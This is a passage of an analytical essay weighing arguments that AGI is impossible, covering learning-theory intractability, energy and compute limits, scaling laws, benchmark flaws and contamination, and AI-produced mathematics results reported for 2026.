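NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob doesn't, or Carol does", can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, but the special case in which every condition mentions only two people, called 2-SAT, is tractable. If one condition is "Ann or Bob comes" and Ann stays at home, Bob must come, which may force somebody else to stay at home. A computer can quickly follow this chain to check for a contradiction. When a condition mentions three people, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply across conditions.

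*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a more relevant example, a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a tiny neural network with two hidden units and one output. Even for this network, it is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard) to decide whether any setting of its connections would classify a given set of examples correctly. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of connections. The theorem still supports Landgrebe and Smith's point that training may never find a suitable network even if one exists.

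Standard learning theory has the same limitation. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that it bounds how badly a learner could do across all possible distributions but doesn't describe how quickly the learner's errors fall on any particular one.

Existing chatbots suggest that human behaviour is one of the easier cases. Suppose that a behaviour is a string of a hundred characters typed in reply to a question. A person would type hardly any of the possible strings, so choosing one at random almost never works. A chatbot that gave one passable reply in a hundred would do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI systems look human only in lax tests, and that rigorous ones expose the differences. Such tests may well show that the likeness is poor, but Ingenia's standard is only slightly better than random typing, and today's chatbots very probably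 meet it.

The theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer without limit, so it gives no figure for the computation needed at any particular length, such as a ten-minute conversation. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. This is too strong, because encryption relies on certain problems being hard at the lengths people actually use. But nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is such a problem.

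People also make progress on problems that are intractable in general. In 2021 Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij found that working out which mental processes could have produced an observed behaviour is intractable. Cognitive scientists do this work every day, and van Rooij and colleagues still expect them to advance slowly through careful theorising. Engineers might make similar progress.

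### The limit on the program's length

Hirahara's result suggests another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real AI. In the cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, a string's label is 1 if the digits at certain positions add up to an odd number. As Hirahara notes, a rule like this is easy to find from examples. Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, is enough. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would produce the same labels.

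Writing the rule down takes about *n* bits, one for each position, to record whether that digit counts. If *K* were slightly larger than *n*, Ingenia could solve all of these cases by finding the rule and writing it as a program. The proof therefore depends on cases in which the program can be no longer, roughly, than the description of a single situation. Nobody builds AI under such a limit. A large language model uses far more memory than any conversation it can process, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves allow Ingenia to buy more memory.

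If modern cryptography is secure, some rules cannot be learned efficiently, even by a learner that can write much longer programs. But proving that learning is NP-hard when program length is not tightly limited has been very difficult. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, June 2026) still relies on two unproved assumptions for its results, one about cryptography and the other about the lengths of logical proofs.

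### Obstacles to repairing the proof

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. He thinks someone could try to reduce a hard problem to learning from real human data, but he sees several obstacles.

A mathematical proof about the distribution of human behaviour has to specify that distribution, which requires a precise definition of "human-like". Psychology is nowhere near able to do this. A defender of the argument might say that human behaviour is so varied that it is "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find a proof of that very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not provide one.

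Another way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so much that nobody could recover the rule from examples. But people have small working memories and would need pen and paper for most of these calculations. If the training data included what they wrote down, learning might become much easier. If it left those steps out, the task could become unreasonable. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key. People may also mostly follow well-known algorithms, which a learner could find as computer code in its training data.

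The proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into every learner, known as its *inductive biases*. These matter because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that when all rules are equally likely, no learner predicts unseen cases better on average than any other. For example, suppose each of the eight strings of three binary digits has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Exactly two rules fit those labels, and they disagree about the eighth. If both are equally likely, every way of guessing the eighth label is right half the time.

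Learning works in practice because the world is not like this, and some learners make assumptions that suit it. Convolutional networks, which made the breakthrough on ImageNet, are designed to recognise a pattern such as an edge wherever it appears in a picture. The assumption behind this design suits photographs, though it would not suit arbitrary grids of numbers. Guerzhoy argues that a learner could similarly have biases that suit human behaviour, even if a blind search would be hopeless. He accepts that people might never find them. Children show how much a good starting point can help. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, starting with brains that evolution has shaped for the purpose.

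Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues from evolution. If producing creatures that can talk is intractable for any physical process, then the Earth produced us by an almost unbelievable fluke, unless P = NP. This doesn't directly contradict the Ingenia theorem, because evolution had no humans to copy and so did not learn from examples of human behaviour. But van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia may use any means of producing the AI, and imitating evolution would be one of them.

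### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They were writing for psychologists, some of whom have begun to replace human participants with AI systems. Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". At best, she says, companies will produce a "decoy", something that looks impressive and tricks people into thinking it can act like a human.

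"Never" is stronger than the wording the 2024 paper used about what engineers might build in the next few decades. Van Rooij bases it on the group's earlier research rather than on a new theorem. The release doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection, which appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have answered the objection directly.

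Guest has a better argument against treating AI systems as theories of the mind. People made tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain the tides, and a system that predicts what people will do may likewise fail to explain why they do it. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful, and it doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem. It is somewhat at odds with the theorem, because a program that predicted human behaviour as well as a tide table predicts high water would easily pass Ingenia's test, whether or not it explained anything.

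### What a successful proof would have to show

A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to start with features that the behaviour certainly has, and then reduce a hard problem to learning behaviour with those features. It would have to cover a wide range of ways in which people might behave, rather than a single fixed pattern. If some program behaves as people do, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a very fast "learning method" exists that ignores the data and prints out that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but its existence would refute the claim that no tractable method exists. The proof would also have to show that engineers could not know enough in advance to narrow the range down to something learnable.

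The argument would also have to allow programs of any length that engineers can build, and estimate how much computation they would need for situations of realistic length. Even then, it would rule out only machines that behave like people. To rule out AGI, it would have to cover machines that did our work in unfamiliar ways, the way chess programs already play chess.

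## Limits of physics, data and cost

A machine could be possible to build and still cost more than anyone could pay. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't give an estimate of the resources human-level AI would need, but physics and engineering allow rough estimates. The laws of nature set a minimum energy for most kinds of computing. Budgets limit how many chips, power stations and pages of text developers can get by a given date. Today's methods might also be too inefficient at turning those resources into capability. Of these, only a limit set by nature could make AGI impossible in principle, because budgets can grow and people can invent new methods.

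### The energy cost of computing

Computers constantly throw information away. When one adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, nobody can tell from the result which numbers it started with. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2016 a team flipped a tiny magnetic bit using only 44% more than that.

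Commercial chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, as its benchmark. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase about 240 million bits at that minimum. Each operation erases many bits, so the real waste is smaller than this figure suggests, but still enormous.

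Ho and colleagues then estimated how far engineers could improve chips of the present type. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

A reliable transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a 4-bit multiplication takes about 30 switches. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and sampled many combinations. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s.

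Even this estimate isn't a limit of nature, because it leaves out chips that compute with light, chips that store data where they process it, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum. Nobody knows whether reversible computers could be fast enough to be useful, so forecasters shouldn't count on them. But present hardware could still improve a lot without them.

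### What a brain costs to run

The human brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026). That is about half a kilowatt-hour a day, which would cost an American factory 5 cents. Over its first twenty years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, or $350 worth. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models. These figures leave out the energy used by evolution, which gave brains a head start.

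No law of physics makes general intelligence expensive to run. A digital computer might need more power than a brain, but a sceptic who argues from energy use has to explain why the computer would need so much more that nobody could afford to run it.

The amount of computation needed to match a brain is very uncertain. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. One was to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. One operation per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and allowing a hundred times more for complications raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. Another method used Landauer's bound, which implies that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.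 This suggests a rough upper limit on its computation.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Combining these figures with those of Ho and colleagues gives the power a machine would need:

| Operations a second | Power using H100 chips | Power at Ho and colleagues' central limit |
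|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the count of signals) | 7 watts | 0.03 watts |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 700 watts | 3.4 watts |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the count of signals) | 70 kilowatts | 340 watts |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 700 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts |

In the second row, one chip does the work. Ho and colleagues put its 2023 price at $30,000. With about $3,000 of electricity over five years, it would cost around 75 cents an hour to own and run. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Brain Efficiency*, its author reaches a similar power figure, about 1 kilowatt for each brain-sized system. That is far more power than a brain uses, but its cost is tiny compared with a wage. In the last row, a single artificial mind would need a large power station, which would be an absurd way to replace an office worker but not physically impossible.

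These estimates assume that somebody has the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. They also assume enough memory and fast enough connections, and they leave out the cost of training, which is much greater than the cost of using a system once.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a very different answer. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours. They scale this up to a human brain, correct for the slowness, and conclude that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as computers. Then they multiply:

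power needed = power of one brain × relative inefficiency × number of brains to beat × margin of superiority

Assuming 12 watts for a brain and a threefold margin, an AI would need almost 10¹⁵ watts to outperform one person, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. It would need 8 billion times as much to outperform all 8 billion of us together.

Nearly all of this comes from the assumption that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Carlsmith applies the same approach to an older Nvidia chip, the V100, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one operation per transistor per tick would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

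Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but they think leaving out that detail might save a factor of only about a thousand, because the machine would still have to do the same amount of computation. They don't show this. If one H100 is enough to match a brain, their formula gives about 2 kilowatts for outperforming one person, instead of 10¹⁵ watts. They also deny only that superintelligence is possible with present semiconductors. They write that it isn't impossible in principle, suggest that machines made from organic molecules might achieve it, and reject Roli and colleagues' view that only organisms can have agency.

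### Text, power, chips and money

Shortages could hold AI back long before physics does. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, if trends continued, developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This matters less if models can learn from material produced by other models. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a cheap and rather odd way to make such material. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and his colleagues wanted examples of programmers fixing bugs. They picked a random part of some working software and told a model that there was a bug nearby. There was no bug, but the model found other things to improve, such as missing checks and inaccurate documentation. The model then wrote a bug report about its own change and tried again from the report. The team compared the two attempts and looked for a partial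 match.

A smaller model trained on this material could rival or beat the model that produced it when both worked on the software the smaller one had studied. Software is a favourable case because working programs are plentiful and contain a lot of reliable information. Inventing useful examples of how patients respond to a new drug, for instance, would be harder. A shortage of text is therefore a constraint in some fields, but models can still have other material to learn from when web pages run out.

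Electricity is harder to replace. According to ECOticias, the International Energy Agency found that data centres' demand rose 17% in 2025 and projects that it will reach about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That is an average of about 108 gigawatts, enough to run roughly 100 million brain-sized systems at 1 kilowatt each. The agency also reports that the power needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, though people keep finding more tasks, and that grids often expand more slowly than new hardware arrives.

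In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI judged that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as was used for GPT-4. It expected power and the supply of chips to be the tightest constraints. These can delay AI by years, but they aren't permanent limits, because people can go on building power stations and chip factories after 2030.

Money might run out sooner if the investors putting hundreds of billions of dollars into hardware decide that the returns are too small. That would most likely cause a stall. The price of computation also has a lower limit, at least for chips of the present type. An H100 and its electricity cost about $33,000 over five years. If the chip were free, the same computation would cost only the $3,000 spent on electricity, which is 11 times less. If the chip were also 207 times as energy-efficient, the computation would cost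 about 2,300 times less than it does now. Any further reduction would require cheaper electricity or another kind of computer.

### Diminishing returns

Whether a factor of 2,300 is a lot depends on how much capability it buys. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss of language models, their average error in predicting text, fell as training grew. They found that it followed a power law:

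loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor x for which x^(−0.05) = 1/2. So x = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Reduction in loss | Compute needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 8 times |
| 25% | 315 times |
| 50% | 1,048,576 times |

Even after the 2,300-fold fall in price, halving the loss would cost about 460 times as much as the original training run, which looks close to a hard limit. Chiel and colleagues complain that AI's energy use is growing exponentially while its abilities improve only slightly.

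But the exponent is a measurement of one way of training models in 2020. Loss also can't fall to zero, because writers have real choices and nobody, however intelligent, can predict every next word of a text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula that included a floor for this unavoidable error. In their fit, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving that part takes about 100 times the compute. A million times the compute would leave about an eighth of it.

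No one knows what loss corresponds to human-level ability. A small improvement in predicting text may come from learning something important, such as how to keep track of a long argument. Two models with about the same loss can also differ greatly in what they can do, as GPT-4o and o3 showed.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, twenty halvings would take a little over 13 years and would offset the factor of a million. The trend might not continue, since the easiest improvements may come first.

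Some gains need hardly any compute. Dettmers worked with a small model that could fix almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. The model kept misspelling the names of functions when it tried to look them up. When he matched its attempts to the nearest real name, its score rose to 7%. Ensuring that it always closed its commands properly raised the score to 14%, and similar changes raised it to 24%, close to the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

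Since late 2024, developers have also let models use more computation to work through a problem at length before answering. This too has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by roughly equal amounts each time the computation was multiplied by the same factor. Developers have to recover the one-time cost of training from all users, but someone with a very valuable question can pay for more computation on that question alone. AI could therefore reach human level at some tasks while remaining too expensive for routine use.

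### Doubts about today's methods

Many researchers think spending more on today's methods won't be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field, along with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

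The percentage probably doesn't cover all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those in the chapter called *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The question behind the percentage also covered every current approach, not only language models. "Current" meant early 2025, so we can't infer from the answers what the same people would think of methods invented since then.

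The question behind the 76% was only about current approaches, so the result also doesn't show that most respondents think AGI is impossible. The Decoder also reports that over 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working partly with explicit rules and logic, which is an opinion about how to build such a system. AAAI's panel wrote in the chapter on AI with a body that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to agents that match or exceed human performance. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient, and its headline is a fair reading of that result.

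Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, thinks neural networks need structured reasoning added to them. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that a language model might propose an answer and a symbolic program could then check whether it made sense. Developers can already connect language models to calculators and proof checkers, so this remedy doesn't require starting over.

Yann LeCun is more dismissive of large language models (LLMs). In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. But he has spent his career trying to build more capable machines, and he co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that sets superhuman adaptability as the field's goal. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2024 that language models were a detour on the way to AGI. The next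 year he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI by combining neural networks with programs that write other programs. If LeCun and Chollet are right, the methods they criticise will not produce AGI. That is perhaps a reason for forecasters to expect AGI later, but not a reason to expect that it will never come.

Dettmers is an exception. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he does deny that anyone will build AGI, mainly on grounds of hardware and cost. His argument is roughly this:

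1. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources.
2. Until recently, better chips supplied most of that growth at a roughly constant cost.
3. Chips have almost stopped improving, because moving data around costs more than doing arithmetic and designers have used up their one-off tricks, such as working with less precise numbers.
4. So scaling has perhaps one or two years left, and AGI will not happen.

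The first step describes the power law fairly, although better algorithms weaken it. The third is more doubtful. Ho and colleagues included the energy used by wires and still found room for a large improvement. But their most optimistic cases assume wires with a tenth of today's capacitance per metre, a figure that has barely changed in over a decade. Dettmers could be right that chips will improve slowly for years, even though physics would allow much more progress.

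The larger gap in the argument is that the end of cheap scaling wouldn't mean AGI will never happen. Dettmers doesn't estimate how much computation AGI needs, so he can't show that it lies beyond what people will be able to afford. Carlsmith's figures suggest that existing chips may already be fast enough to run it. Dettmers also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support a larger one. Even if that is true, the limit doesn't apply to data centres, which can draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

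Dettmers's conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to do physical work. He expects robots to remain limited because data about the physical world is so expensive to collect. A machine that matched people at every kind of desk work would not meet his definition, though it would meet one that covered only cognitive tasks. He still considers AI useful. In a later post he advises people to have AI agents write more than 90% of their code and text, and says that a model wrote more than 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*.

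## What AI results up to 2026 show about the impossibility claims

Existing machines can refute an impossibility claim only if the claim rules out something observable. Searle's argument rules out no behaviour, and Lucas's rules out only one odd sentence of arithmetic for each consistent machine. Landgrebe and Smith make a more testable claim. They predict that machines will fail tests with constantly renewed material, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or part of a word). Their essay came out on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

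### What is wrong with test scores

Developers usually point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Landgrebe and Smith distrust these scores, with good reason. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a selection of 500 problems from SWE-bench, the test built from real bug reports. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

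OpenAI had asked engineers to review 138 problems its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had requested.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. These flaws make models look worse than they are, because the tests reject correct work.

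Contamination has the opposite effect. It happens when the answers to a test get into a model's training data, which is hard to prevent when the test comes from public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which was not in the task's description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about every task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Google's could do it from a task's ID alone.

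The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. If 82 of its problems were faulty and the rest were sound, a model that solved all the sound ones without relying on memorized solutions would score about 84%. A score of 80.9% could therefore reflect excellent engineering, or weaker engineering helped by memorized solutions, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder replacement on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release. That figure was out of date when they cited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. By that estimate, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at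 least ten or so points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

All this fits Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith's other example is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

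### Problems whose answers nobody knew

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems designed to rule out memorized answers. Nobody knew a solution to any of them when Epoch AI chose them, but a computer program can check whatever a model proposes. One problem asks for a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can quickly check a grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding one that works is much harder because there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids.

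Computers can also check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so basic that a program can verify each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Another problem that Landgrebe and Smith raise is that AI systems used as judges tend to prefer long answers with impressive citations. Lean avoids this problem because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

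AI systems began solving important open problems in 2026, three years after leading models had struggled with arithmetic. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. Their computer-checked proof shows that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force.

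On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

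OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day, with a Lean version. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard too, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

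Another October result came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It places all the zeros that matter on a single line, where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x:

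- with the October result, the error is at most roughly x^(7/8)
- with the full Riemann hypothesis, it is at most roughly x^(1/2)

If x is 10¹⁶, the first limit is about 10¹⁴ and the second about 10⁸. Until October, nobody had ruled out more than a thin, narrowing strip at the edge of the region where the zeros could be.

About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a proof of more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of Lean code to verify it.

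Companies choose which successes to announce, so it is more informative to start with a list of open problems and count how many have been resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during this wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not just good at finding counterexamples.

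### Could the answers have leaked anyway?

A problem listed as "open" has sometimes already been solved without the list's keeper knowing. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on a well-known list of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A model could have picked up an obscure solution like these from its training data. That explanation wouldn't be credible for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone who had already found one would be world-famous.

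Unpublished work might also leak. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about work that he and Alpöge had not yet published. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for credit, but hearing about a promising method would not have given OpenAI a finished proof to copy.

A sceptic could also argue that people supplied the important ideas. This is harder to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge worked on it with Claude. But the evidence for what AI can do alone doesn't depend on that proof. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* already described AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof" that such contributions are possible.

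### What this does to the claim about training data

Taken literally, the prediction that machines cannot cope with new sequences of tokens was false long before 2026. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹⁴ of them. Even if only one in a trillion trillion of the rest made sense, there would still be about 10⁷⁰ sensible sequences that the model had never seen, and chatbots respond to such sequences every day.

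Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean something stronger, that machines can't cope with material that is new in *kind*. The evidence from mathematics is more interesting here. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), likes to use a construction from ergodic theory to replace one kind of geometric object with another. He found this trick in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. So the solutions used a published trick but were not themselves in the published literature. Similarly, the main contribution of the October result on the zeros of Riemann's function was, by its own description, to make two existing methods work together.

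If reusing a trick in an unexpected place counts as coping with something new when Sauer does it, it should also count when a machine does it. Calling this mere recombination would apply to mathematicians too, if they have only a few tricks that they apply again and again, a common view that Sauer mentions. The machine's reuse of a trick also looks like a new use for an old tool, which Roli and colleagues said no algorithm could find, although their examples were mostly physical objects.

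The results also don't fit van Rooij's description of AI systems as "decoys", since Lean rejects a proof that looks right but isn't valid. Her claim was about human-level cognition in general, though, and a 250,000-page proof is little evidence that a machine thinks like a person.

Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that success in mathematics tells us little about how well AI copes with a changing environment. A mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis stays the same while people work on it, but markets, conversations and wars change, and Landgrebe and Smith based their conclusion on the difficulty of modelling such systems. I think their prediction has failed as they worded it, but their broader thesis could still be true.

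OpenAI's model also failed on most of the problems it tried, though human mathematicians had not solved any of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 major open problems, which implies that it made progress on about 9%.

### Checkable and open-ended work

A formal proof is unusually easy to check, which helps developers train models as well as helping examiners grade them. Developers can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it whenever the checker accepts the answer. No such checker exists for a business strategy or a history of the Ottoman Empire. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the policy researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

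Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Leading AI conferences also reject most papers by humans, so rejection alone doesn't prove the agents incapable, but Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do this kind of research. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If the results didn't improve over several generations of models while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, that would be good evidence of a limit on current methods. One round can't show such a limit, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly.

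Mathematics also includes open-ended work that Lean cannot grade, such as explaining a proof well or deciding which question to ask next. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the Riemann proof as unreadable to humans. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they still want to know why. Aaronson expects that people who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers could use them to do all sorts of new things, though he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results so far.

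The gap might come from the training data. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that models lack certain brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour. Examples include knowing how sure to be of one's own judgement, learning throughout life, and common sense about other people. Benchmarks barely measure these abilities, so high scores can hide serious weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues suggest training AI on large datasets about the brain, which don't exist yet. If they are right, today's training is missing something important, but people could supply it.

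### Robots and housework

Robots remain much less capable than software, so a sceptic who predicted only that physical work would be harder for machines than mathematics has been fairly accurate so far. Clearing a table, for example, means handling a wine glass, a greasy pan and a half-eaten cake in a kitchen whose layout the robot's designers have never seen. Even in the fastest of the OECD's four scenarios, robots mostly still lag in 2030.

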